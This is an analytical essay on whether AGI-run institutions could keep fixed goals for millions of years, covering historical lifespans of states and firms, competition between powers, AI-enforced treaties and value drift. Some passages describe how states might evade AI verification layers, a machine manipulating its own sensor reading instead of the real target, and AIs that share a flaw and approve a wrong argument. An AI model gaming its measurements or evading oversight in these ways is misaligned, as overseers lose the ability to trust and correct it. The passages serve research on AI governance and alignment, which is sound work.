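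AGI staff with no private ambitions wouldn't try to enrich themselves, but they could still build a system that nobody can safely change. Hanson ends the post with open questions, including whether keeping global institutions very simple and modular would be enough.

His recent writing applies the same idea to culture. In a passage quoted in Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he argues that cultures stay well adapted only if there is enough variety and selection among them to keep up with drift and a changing environment. An institution that enforces one set of values everywhere would have little of either. In another recent post on Overcoming Bias, he says he is now "a bit more optimistic about solving cultural drift" if human-level AI or emulations arrive before our civilisation falls. Several readers took him to mean that many AI cultures would compete and the better adapted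 ones would spread. If so, his optimism doesn't support founders who want a single goal to last.

### Why should ours be the values that last?

Tomasik asks us to imagine a small mammal doing science 50 million years ago. It notices that mammals' tails have been getting longer since the dinosaurs died out and predicts that they will keep getting longer forever. He thinks we make the same mistake when we expect a compassionate future because compassion has grown for a few centuries. Our descendants may differ from us as much as we differ from that mammal, in their values as well as their bodies. So he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that "this time is different".

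He supports this with a version of the Copernican principle, the idea that we should be slow to believe we occupy a special position. Life has existed for billions of years, so it would be very surprising if twenty-first-century humans, of all the creatures that have ever lived, were the ones whose values lasted for billions more.

This is a good argument against assuming that present human values will win, but a weaker one against durable institutions. If values ever become fixed, somebody's values will last, and those people will be in a special position, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. Tomasik accepts this possibility. He compares history to a golf ball that rolls around a course for a long time, may eventually fall into a hole, and then stays there until something knocks it out. He thinks preserving goals looks "pretty hard", and that if it does happen, values may have drifted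 so far by then that we would find them almost completely alien.

Proponents of AGI-based institutions can also meet the burden of proof. The mammal could only extrapolate from a trend, whereas these proponents describe a mechanism: exact copies of minds, which no earlier creature could make. They still have to show that it works.

Tomasik also expects AGI to speed up value drift unless somebody makes a vigorous effort to prevent it. Human values have drifted a lot, but some principles turn up in nearly every culture, presumably because human brains are similar and evolve slowly. Software lacks this constraint, since its owners can change its goals or redesign it entirely in very little time. A reader of "On Value Drift" likewise noted that an AI's values can change with the next software update.

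Easy editing also makes repair easier, because an institution can restore an AI to an earlier state, which it can't do with a human official. So editable minds probably widen the range of outcomes. An institution that controls every update could be more stable than any human government, but losing that control for an afternoon could change it more than a human government changes in a century.

### How long states, firms and constitutions last

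*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that states grow fragile as they age. The researchers applied survival analysis, a method used to study deaths in a population or failures in machines, to premodern states. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they built a database of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and checked the results against a second database with 291 entries. In both, the risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate. The average state lasted roughly 200 years.

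Hanson added this paper to his post on rot as evidence that states decay, and it partly supports him. If states never aged but some were sturdier than others, the fragile ones would fall first, and the risk among the survivors would decline over time. Differences in sturdiness therefore cannot explain a rising risk, so something about the states must have changed as they got older.

That something could be the loss of an early advantage rather than decay. A new state has usually just beaten its rivals, and it may be unusually safe until that advantage wears off. Scheffer and colleagues describe a benefit of youth that fades. They suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity, but we cannot tell from the survival curves which of these was at work.

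The data also have problems. A state could "end" because a new elite took over or because its whole society collapsed, and these are very different events. Dates can be uncertain too, so the researchers used ranges. For example, Crusaders seized and partitioned Constantinople in 1204, but it did not fall to the Turks until 1453.

Other studies find no ageing. Samuel Arbesman had earlier found that, among about forty empires, an old one was no more likely to fall in a given year than a young one. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, found much the same for firms. They examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, counting a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped. Their estimates of the yearly risk of death range from about 5% to 10% depending on the method, and the risk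 hardly changes with age. Half of listed companies disappear within about ten years.

So firms do end, but these figures do not show that they become more likely to end as they age. Hanson acknowledges this in his post and relies instead on evidence that older firms grow more slowly.

National constitutions typically don't last much longer than companies. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that constitutions written since 1789 have a life expectancy of 19 years. It also finds that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend.

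We can turn these lifespans into rough annual hazard rates and compare them with one in a hundred million, the rate that gives a 99% chance of lasting a million years.

| | Typical lifespan | Rough chance of ending in a given year | How many times lower it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Half gone in about 10 years | 1 in 14 | 7 million |
| National constitutions | 19 years | 1 in 19 | 5 million |
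| Premodern states | About 200 years | 1 in 200 | 500,000 |

The figure for states is an average over their lives, so it is too high for young states and too low for old ones. But even a tenfold error would be small compared with a gap of 500,000.

None of these studies measured whether an organisation kept its goals. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the company deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. An acquired company may go on doing exactly what it did before. A company can also replace its managers, products and purpose and still count as alive. The second problem matters more for our question, because it means organisations lose their original goals more often than they disappear.

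Institutions may even have to change their goals to survive for long. University of Exeter researcher Tim Lenton, a co-author of the study of states, said that some societies came through crises and lived much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process". The finding that flexible constitutions last longer also supports this. Few institutions in the past combined long life with a fixed goal, though founders could keep the goal fixed and allow the methods to change.

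### What a steady rate leaves out

Philosophers have built this kind of decay into models of the far future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by Tarsney, asks whether anything we do now can predictably improve the world more than a thousand years from now. Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state and have it stay there, such as a state in which a constitution protects certain rights. He calls a state persistent if it has a low chance of ending in each unit of time.

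In his model, events that would cancel the effect arrive at a constant hazard rate, *r*. If a constitution did the same amount of good every year, its total expected good would be that amount divided by *r*. It would be expected to do 200 years' worth of good if cancelling events came once every 200 years on average, and 100 million years' worth if they came once every 100 million years.

Tarsney also considers what would have happened without the founders. If someone else would have introduced the same constitution 300 years later, the founders made a difference for only 300 years, even if the constitution lasts for a million. This matters a great deal when deciding whether to found an institution, but it doesn't affect whether the institution can survive.

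A steady death rate is a reasonable assumption for companies on average, but not for the longest-lived ones. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 100 million companies faced a constant 10% yearly risk of dying, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for many centuries. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest in the world, was founded in AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Some companies must therefore face much lower risks than average, and researchers who looked only at averages would not have predicted their survival.

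The same could be true of AGI-based institutions, so even someone who finds the historical record very persuasive should assign some probability to a design with a far lower risk. Averaging that low risk with the historical one before calculating the chance of survival would hide that possibility. Tarsney likewise finds that uncertainty about the numbers strengthens the case for trying to influence the far future, but makes that case depend on small probabilities of enormous effects.

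### Which causes would machines escape?

How much weight the record deserves depends on why past regimes ended and whether the same causes would affect machines.

A world government would be free from foreign invasion and from the subtler ways foreigners can destabilise a regime. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. It also cites Japan, which almost entirely gave up guns while it was isolated, but whose government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An institution that ruled only one country would still face both problems.

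Death and succession would also disappear as causes. For a dictator who would otherwise have ruled for ten years, the four extra years in Sandberg's estimate would reduce the yearly risk of losing power only from about 10% to 7%. But Caplan's point about succession matters more for an institution with a fixed goal, because a peaceful handover to a leader with different ideas counts as a failure even if the state survives. The institution could still face something like succession whenever it replaced its AGI with a new model.

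An AGI-run institution would only partly escape the threat from new technology. The threat would end at technological maturity, but until then the institution would face inventions nobody foresaw. AGI staff may be less open to the new ideas that come with those inventions. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a monarchy may need its subjects to hold religious beliefs that justify the king's rule, because their egalitarian instincts would otherwise lead them to object. Such a regime is at risk when the printing press spreads a rival religion. AGI staff, by contrast, could share the institution's goal without needing a supporting ideology that someone could refute.

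Disloyal staff would be much less dangerous if alignment works, but perhaps more dangerous if it doesn't, since the AGI would run everything. Finnveden and colleagues note that coups sometimes make a regime more stable by stopping a leader from changing it, so removing the possibility of a coup also removes a safeguard. If a faulty AGI at the top began to reinterpret the constitution, founders would want the army to refuse its orders.

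Listing causes this way may miss what made past states vulnerable. Conquests, coups and droughts are easy to spot, but *The vulnerability of aging states* argues that asking why some states withstood them is just as important. Its co-author Tim Kohler, an archaeologist, said in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society. A young state may survive the same drought that destroys an old one, and preventing that drought would save the old state that time but leave it fragile.

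In many systems, slower recovery from each successive crisis is a warning that a larger breakdown is close. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States may be an example. *Resilience* describes crises there around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population and maize farming declined and violence rose. Each recovery was slower than the last.

Some of the internal causes that Scheffer and colleagues suggest would affect machines less. AGI does not need good harvests, and inequality is less dangerous to a regime that its subjects cannot overthrow. Growing complexity is the part of Hanson's argument that applies best to AGI, because an institution of machines would still accumulate rules, software and dependencies as a human one does.

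Even a small remaining cause could end an institution over such a long time. If complexity accounted for only 1% of the risk that premodern states faced, and AGI removed the rest, the yearly risk would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000. An institution would then last 20,000 years on average, but its chance of lasting a million years would still be practically zero.

A million years may also be longer for machines than for us. Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, quoted in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that a typical emulation might experience a thousand years in the time that humans experience one. If the constitutional AGI and its staff ran at that speed, a million calendar years would contain a billion years of rulings, repairs and workarounds. Running faster would not make conquest or asteroids more frequent, but it might speed up rot, which depends on how much gets changed. The founders could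 run the AGI more slowly, at least if they had no fast-moving rivals or citizens to keep up with.

### Starting again from the stored original

Proponents can reply that human institutions decay partly because nobody can return them to their original condition. An AGI-based institution could shut down its tangled administration and restart from a stored copy of the original. This would renew the institution as new firms renew a market, but its goal would stay the same.

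The reply is strong against drift inside the AGI's mind but weaker against rot, much of which happens outside any mind. An original restored after 100,000 years would face unfamiliar machines, and property, contracts and citizenship would all depend on rulings made since it was stored. Restoring a backup brings back a program suited to past needs, whereas programmers who replace an old program write the new one for present needs.

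But the original is a general intelligence, so it could write the new program itself. It could study the present world and design a simpler administration that keeps the constitution's aims. It would have no attachment to the old system, whereas a human government attempting the same reform, as Justinian did with Roman law, would have to rely on officials who had grown up under that system.

The institution would have to decide how much of itself to replace at a time. Courts and power stations could stay open if it rebuilt one office after another, but each new office would have to work with the old ones and copy many of their dependencies. Rebuilding everything at once could remove those dependencies, but a mistake could bring down the whole institution. Programmers face the same choice with large software systems today.

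Restarts also add risk. An institution that restarts every 1,000 years will do so about 1,000 times in a million years. For a 99% chance that none of these restarts fails, each must have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. With a restart every century, the limit is about 1 in 1,000,000. Restarting less often reduces this risk, but it gives decay more time to build up and leaves more to fix each time.

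The institution can practise a restart. If it rehearsed the procedure about 300,000 times on simulated copies of its administration without a failure, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the risk of failure in those simulations was below 1 in 100,000. Decay is harder to rehearse because it builds up over centuries from changes that each seemed reasonable at the time. Restarting on a fixed schedule would therefore be safer than waiting for the staff to notice a problem.

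Founders could also try to prevent rot instead of repairing it. In Hanson's account, software rots because people keep changing it to suit new users and new hardware. An institution would need far fewer changes if it banned new technology and kept its society almost the same. If it let its citizens keep inventing, it would have to keep changing its own machinery and would need restarts that work almost every time.

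## The case that competition will decide what goals survive

A ban on new technology would protect only an institution without rivals. If a neighbouring country kept inventing, the constitutional AGI would have to match its weapons and wealth or risk conquest. Even if the AGI's values never drifted and its administration never deteriorated, its constitution would slow its growth, because elections take time and citizens keep land that power stations could use. A rival that accepted no such limits could grow faster. On this view, the goals that last are the ones that least restrict their holders' growth, however carefully other institutions preserve theirs.

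### Futures that nobody chooses

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi compares this direction with what the most powerful actors would have chosen beforehand if they could have steered. A future does not count as evolutionary just because firms compete for customers under deliberately chosen laws, or because a compromise leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied. The definition leaves open whether the result is good or bad.

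His main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers could, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected the change, but they had no way to decide together. Even a band of hunters perfectly loyal to its traditions would have lost its land.

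Competition can also change what the winners want. Assadi imagines an economy of digital minds that can be copied and edited. If minds that concentrate better or fear failure more do better work, there will be more copies of them, and eventually the minds that run the world might have goals that nobody picked.

Competition seems weaker than this today. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably slow their economic growth. Assadi gives two reasons why countries may not stay free to make such choices. Most people now live far above subsistence, but if resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually bring them back down to it. Technology also changes too fast for the institutions best suited to one period to spread before the next begins, but they would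 have time to spread if invention stopped.

Assadi's second reason complicates MacAskill's case for stability at technological maturity. If several rivals remained at that point, a tiny competitive advantage would have thousands of years to take effect. Maturity therefore helps far more if an institution has already won than if it is still competing at a disadvantage.

### Three ways out, and a lower bound

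Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could do the same if they coordinated strongly. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and enforced the rota themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors, as the people of the Andaman Islands could before farming societies had ships able to reach them.

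If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 60%, 70% and 60% should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 25% or more. If they also see a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, that lower bound falls to 20%. To get it below 1%, they would have to be about 80% sure of each condition in turn, or more than 99% sure of one of them.

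The result is a lower bound because a condition can hold and still fail to help. A world government, for example, might never ban the harmful practices, or it might collapse. Assadi notes that even a government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. But the bound depends on the assumption that competition must win when all three conditions are missing.

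The founders of an AGI-based institution could bring about one of these conditions. Assadi accepts this and lists AGI among the technologies that might let humanity choose its future. But his argument shows that a good design is not enough if the institution has to compete with rivals.

### Selection at its strongest

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what happens when none of the conditions holds. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards further oases. The first to arrive at an oasis keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. Colonists have different values, or values that can change, and each colony acts on its own preferences.

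Suppose colonies at the frontier normally produce more than one surviving offspring each. Some could then grow a little less and travel a little faster. If any do, their descendants pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives on average, which leaves no surplus growth to trade for speed. Colonies don't need to value speed at the start for this to happen, because any that delay their launches, for example to hold elections, fall behind.

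Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and mostly leaves the slow-burning trunks. A durable institution might therefore survive without leading the expansion, and keep its goal for a very long time, by using resources that the leaders don't want. Hanson admits that he has not properly considered slower waves of colonists who might come for those resources later.

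The model also depends on selection over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, whereas settlers who travelled very long distances would pass through few generations and might behave differently. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. His model therefore describes what happens without coordination and cannot be used to predict whether coordination will fail.

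### Losing a goal without losing a war

Competition could also gradually change which goals survive here on Earth. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. These systems have served human interests partly because they depended on human workers, consumers and citizens. As AI replaces people, that dependence disappears. Firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't, and people's loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely.

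David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he sees liberal democracy as an "aberration". In his view, it arose because countries whose people were free and well schooled had stronger economies and armies than their rivals. If so, a constitution that guarantees free elections puts a country at little disadvantage while citizens do the work and the fighting, but every protection for citizens becomes a disadvantage once machines do both. A constitutional AGI would keep enforcing those protections, but the country it governed might gradually lose influence.

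Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the paper gives little reason to expect all humans to lose power if AI is aligned. He agrees that states may neglect citizens whose work has no economic value. But he thinks power would then pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials, and he finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies could lose control too.

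If Davidson is right, there will still be people who could found a durable institution, and few enough of them that an agreement is conceivable. But his reply concerns who holds power, and does not show that competing with one another would leave them free to use it for anything else.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse, and leave out that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The paper quotes a historian who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth slide into powerlessness. But a public able to interrupt a competitive race can also stop founders from fixing one constitution forever.

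### Can a costly goal wait?

A goal need not put its holder at a competitive disadvantage if the holder can delay acting on it. Assadi traces this reply to a 2012 post by Shulman. A group could compete as hard as any other until it was safe, and only then devote its resources to what it valued. This works well for a goal like building as many temples as possible, since an institution can wait ten thousand years before it starts. The constitutional AGI can delay less, because suspending elections for ten thousand years would violate its goal of upholding them.

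Christiano's 2014 argument that capital owners could keep their share of influence points the same way. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, he starts from a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls 1% of the world's resources invests them all and so controls 1% of whatever they produce. He lists four reasons why the world has never worked like this:

- People cannot fix the values of the next generation.
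- Most income goes to workers, so someone with 1% of the capital receives only about 0.3% of world output.
- Governments tax large fortunes or confiscate them.
- Owners die, and the managers who take over want slightly different things.

Machine labour could remove all four obstacles. Owners could pass their values on to machines, and would receive the income from the machines' work. If the machines gained political representation, they could protect their owners' share from redistribution. A machine manager could also stay in charge indefinitely. Christiano called the conclusion plausible but "very far from certain".

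His model has its own form of selection, however, in which patient owners, who reinvest everything, gradually displace those who spend. Suppose two blocs start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends enough on its citizens to grow by only 4%. After 500 years, the bloc that spends more has less than 1% of the combined wealth.

This result depends on how much the economies grow, so faster growth would bring it sooner. The faster bloc's economy doubles about 35 times in those 500 years. If AGI let it double every month, and the other bloc still grew about a fifth more slowly, the same result would take three years. Thirty-five doublings would make an economy about 34 billion times larger, so growth might stop before then. The gap between the blocs would then stop widening, unless the richer one used its lead to attack.

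Even if all owners were equally patient, luck and war would shift wealth between them, so each owner's share would stay constant only in expectation. Christiano thought that even a random disaster that wiped out half of all capitalists would not change each one's expected share.

Tomasik answered that such losses are not random. People with similar values tend to live near one another, and Germany's losses in the Second World War resulted partly from its regime's values. Weaker powers may also band together against whichever state seems about to dominate, or join it if they think it will win. Christiano granted that everyone else might coordinate to stamp out a value held by 10% of people, and that machine intelligence would not change this.

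Even without such conflicts, an expected share offers little security. If shares of the world's wealth rose and fell by fair chance until one owner had everything, an institution that started with 1% would have a 1% chance of ending with everything and a 99% chance of ending with nothing. Its expected share would be 1% throughout. Christiano's argument may therefore help predict the average influence of a set of values, but founders need their own institution to survive in the one history that happens.

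### Treaties that machines enforce

Founders could try to stop the contest by agreement. The main obstacle is a commitment problem. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now.

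MacAskill's essay for Forethought suggests that AGI could enforce such a deal. Both countries would build the treaty into the goals of all their military and police machines. If the stronger country's leaders later ordered an attack that the treaty forbade, their own army would refuse. Before relying on this, each side would need to know that:

- the machines really have the treaty as their goal, even in situations that nobody has tested;
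- this is true of every military and police machine in both countries;
- neither side has hidden machines, or hidden chips and factories that could produce them;
- nobody can secretly change the machines later.

MacAskill thinks that future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, could make this possible in principle. But a country has a strong incentive to hide a flaw where inspectors will miss it. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software to confirm, under a fictional nuclear disarmament treaty, whether an object was a real warhead. The winning entry looked legitimate to expert readers but could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material in it. Neural networks are much harder to read than ordinary programs.

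Research on verifying AI agreements has so far dealt with easier questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined how states could check each other's large-scale AI projects, which use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state has no large undeclared projects in known or secret data centres.

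Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they have run |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared computing adds up to the total |
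| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather their own evidence |

They found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but concluded that a determined state could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

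These methods can help inspectors establish which AI system a country trained and where it runs. But inspectors would still need a reliable test of the system's goals to know whether it would obey a treaty between AGI-based institutions in a crisis. Whistleblowing and interviews also depend on human staff, who would no longer be doing the work. The two sides could build AGI staff that report violations, but each would then have to trust the other's staff.

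Long time spans make verification even harder. If, for illustration, each layer misses half of all violations and the layers fail independently, all six will miss one violation in 64. With one serious attempt to cheat every century, about 156 attempts would go undetected in a million years. A lasting treaty would therefore have to withstand some successful cheating, for example by ensuring that no single violation could give either side a decisive advantage.

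Strong defences would help with this by making small violations less dangerous. MacAskill thinks several powers could coexist indefinitely if defence remained much easier than attack through to technological maturity. He acknowledges that past periods when defence had the advantage were temporary, because attackers eventually learned to overcome castles and trenches.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked whether natural selection would act on several undying institutions with conflicting values. Enforceable treaties or very strong defences might prevent this. Without either, the reader's worry seems right, and the founders would need to eliminate the competition.

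### Would one power come to dominate?

MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. A head start matters more when growth is faster. If economies double every year, a country six months ahead is about 40% richer than its rival. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as rich.

The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. Assadi notes that it raised Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15% and turned a marginal country into a leading power. A similar acceleration might take the United States or China from about 15% to 95%.

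However, several countries might speed up at nearly the same time, and wealth does not translate directly into control. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A country that had fallen far behind economically might still deter an attack. The leading country would need to neutralise that threat or offer its rivals enough to make them join voluntarily. Rivals could also foresee its dominance and act first, as Tomasik's point about coalitions implies.

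A dominant institution could plausibly arise, especially if AI causes very fast growth and one country keeps its lead, but this is far from inevitable. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the question of whether one would arise. Their claim about millions of years applies only if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. That condition is reasonable in an argument about feasibility, but it skips the period when competition would be most dangerous. Whether the institution could then keep its dominance is a separate question.

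### Testing lock-in escape velocity

Even a temporary victory might be enough if it let a government reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Going from ten secure years to more than a million takes 17 terms, each twice as long as the last, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the government's chance of surviving each term stays constant or improves.

| Chance of failing in each term | Chance of lasting 17 terms | Yearly risk needed in the last term |
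|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 42% | 1 in 13 million |
| 5% at first, then half as much each time | 90% | 1 in 860 billion |

If the chance of failure stays at 5% per term, the chance of survival falls towards zero as terms are added. If the chance of failure halves with each term, survival levels off at about 90%. In that case, the first three terms, which last 70 years in total, account for almost nine-tenths of the total risk.

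But the more favourable case requires the yearly risk to fall by three-quarters from each term to the next, because each term is twice as long as the one before and must have half the total risk. Power can reduce the danger from rivals and rebels, but some risks may have a minimum that no government can get below. If that minimum were one in a million a year, roughly Ord's figure for natural risks to humanity, the chance of lasting all 17 terms would drop from 90% to about 24%. If it were one in 100 million, the chance would be 89%, but the institution would still have almost no chance of lasting a billion years.

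History shows little sign of this pattern. Premodern states became more likely to end over their first two centuries, and the risk that a listed company will end hardly changes with age. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may yet have a lasting influence, since some of their values have survived for 250 years in modified form and could shape the institutions that follow AGI. That would be impressive, but people keep modifying the constitution, so its goals are not fixed.

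The argument from competition is therefore strongest against an institution that rules one country among several, must constantly spend resources on its goal, and cannot verify what its rivals are building. To extend the argument to AGI-based institutions in general, its supporters would have to show that this rivalry will continue. A few decades without serious rivals might be enough for one power to entrench itself, and after that even a goal that uses a great deal of its resources could survive. Proponents of AGI-based institutions need to explain how the founders could get through those decades without giving up their goal in order to win.

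## The case that a body which keeps thinking cannot keep its goals fixed

Even if the founders win that contest and the constitutional AGI has no rivals left, it still has to apply its constitution to particular cases, so it has to know what the words refer to. Terms like "citizen", "election" and "property" reflect the world as the founders understood it, and an AGI that goes on learning will eventually understand the world differently. It may then change its mind about what it is supposed to be doing, but if it stops learning to avoid this, it will govern a changing society badly.

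### When the concepts in a goal stop fitting

Much simpler machines can have the same trouble, as de Blanc showed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of what things exist and how they behave. Programmers can define a goal by giving each state in that model a score. If the agent then replaces the model with a better one, it faces an "ontological crisis", because the scored states may not appear in the new model. De Blanc imagines a machine meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It has learned classical physics, so it treats temperature as the movement of atoms. Once it learns quantum physics, its model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it can no longer use the old scores to determine what to aim for.

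Programmers could avoid the crisis by scoring the machine on its own sensor readings, which stay the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build such a machine care about the actual temperature, and the machine might learn to manipulate the reading.

De Blanc looks instead for a way to translate the old goal into the new model. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square scores 1 and the others score 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searches for the way of matching new squares to old ones that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. The table gives the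 best match it found. The last column applies that match to a goal de Blanc did not try, standing in the second square from the left.

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
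| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of reaching the right end is easy to translate because the agent can recognise that end in either model. The agent can identify the second square only by its position, so the goal of reaching that square translates imprecisely. The agent would count standing in the middle of the corridor as half a success, although its original goal was all or nothing.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes unmanageable for large ones. The search also gave different answers from different random starting points, so he kept the best-scoring of ten. Judges who disagree about a constitution have no such score for comparing their interpretations.

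Once people can copy minds, many legal concepts are like the second square. A constitution might forbid anyone to deprive a person of life. Among humans, one body, one set of memories and one stream of experience always go together, so the founders never had to say which of them the clause protects. Suppose a man runs a copy of his emulated brain for an afternoon and then deletes it. He has killed somebody if a person is a stream of experience, but if a person is a set of memories and character traits, almost everything has survived and the loss is more like forgetting an afternoon. Had the copy run for thirty years, he would have killed somebody on either reading, but the clause doesn't specify how long a copy must run before deleting it counts as killing.

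The right to vote has the same problem. The woman with ten thousand copies could be entitled to one vote, to 10,001, or to some number in between that grows as the copies diverge. A closer reading of the text won't settle this, because the founders' concept of a person never distinguished the possibilities. The stored original is a better guide than the text, since it knows why the founders wanted each clause. But it also has only one concept of a person where several are now needed, so at some point it has to make a decision the founders never made. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that shifting concepts seem "especially difficult to handle".

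Some goals are much less vulnerable to changes in how a body understands the world. A ban on destroying cities is one example, since almost any theory of the world will include some way to recognise a destroyed city. Founders who want a goal to last could therefore choose one that refers to unmistakable things, but they would have to leave out much of what people usually want from a constitution.

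### Drift or learning?

When the judges change a ruling, they may have drifted or learned something. Resetting and supervising AGIs cannot distinguish drift from learning. Finnveden and colleagues point out that these precautions suppress all changes in values, including those that come from reflection, which they hope many founders would want. Their three warning signs of drift are meant to help tell the two apart, but each can mislead.

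One sign of drift is a ruling that contradicts something the original judge stated clearly. But a clear statement can rest on a mistake. Suppose the founders instructed the original judge that emulations may not vote because they feel nothing, and later research shows that emulations feel as much as anyone. A judge who then lets them vote contradicts the instruction but respects the reason for it. A court can also drift a long way without contradicting any clear statement if it reinterprets only what the founders left vague.

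Clear statements may also be insincere. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues that morality is in large part a status game, and that people rarely admit this because admitting it lowers their status. If he is right, the archive that founders leave will partly record the values they wanted others to see in them. An AGI that learned its goal from the archive could then faithfully pursue values the founders professed but did not hold.

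Another sign is that a less-informed copy of the judge rejects the ruling after hearing a fair summary of it. An example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether future people will come to agree about ethics, shows why this test can mislead. If someone explained the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC, he might well reject the idea, but only because he lacked the concepts to follow it. The more an institution learns, the more often its sound conclusions will look like betrayals to a copy that has learned nothing. The copy can also accept a bad ruling. It reasons in the same way as the judge but knows fewer facts, so an argument that fooled the judge may fool the copy more easily.

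The remaining sign of drift is that the verdict depends on the order in which judges hear the arguments. Ten arguments can come in about 3.6 million orders, and if one order in a hundred leads to a different verdict, seven judges given random orders have a 93% chance of all missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 judges, which a rich institution could afford. But if an argument misleads judges in every order, adding more judges only makes the institution more confident in the mistake. And where the order does matter, the judges may not have drifted. The constitution may have no answer to the question, so that whatever they hear first decides the verdict.

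### An argument that fools every copy

Dai raised the problem of a shared mistake on the day the summary of *AGI and Lock-in* appeared on the forum. He imagined a civilisation committed to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only happiness and suffering matter in themselves. It turns its resources into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the civilisation's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that keeps them from seeing the error. They check and approve the argument, then start building something that no longer serves their goal, mistakenly believing that it is an improvement.

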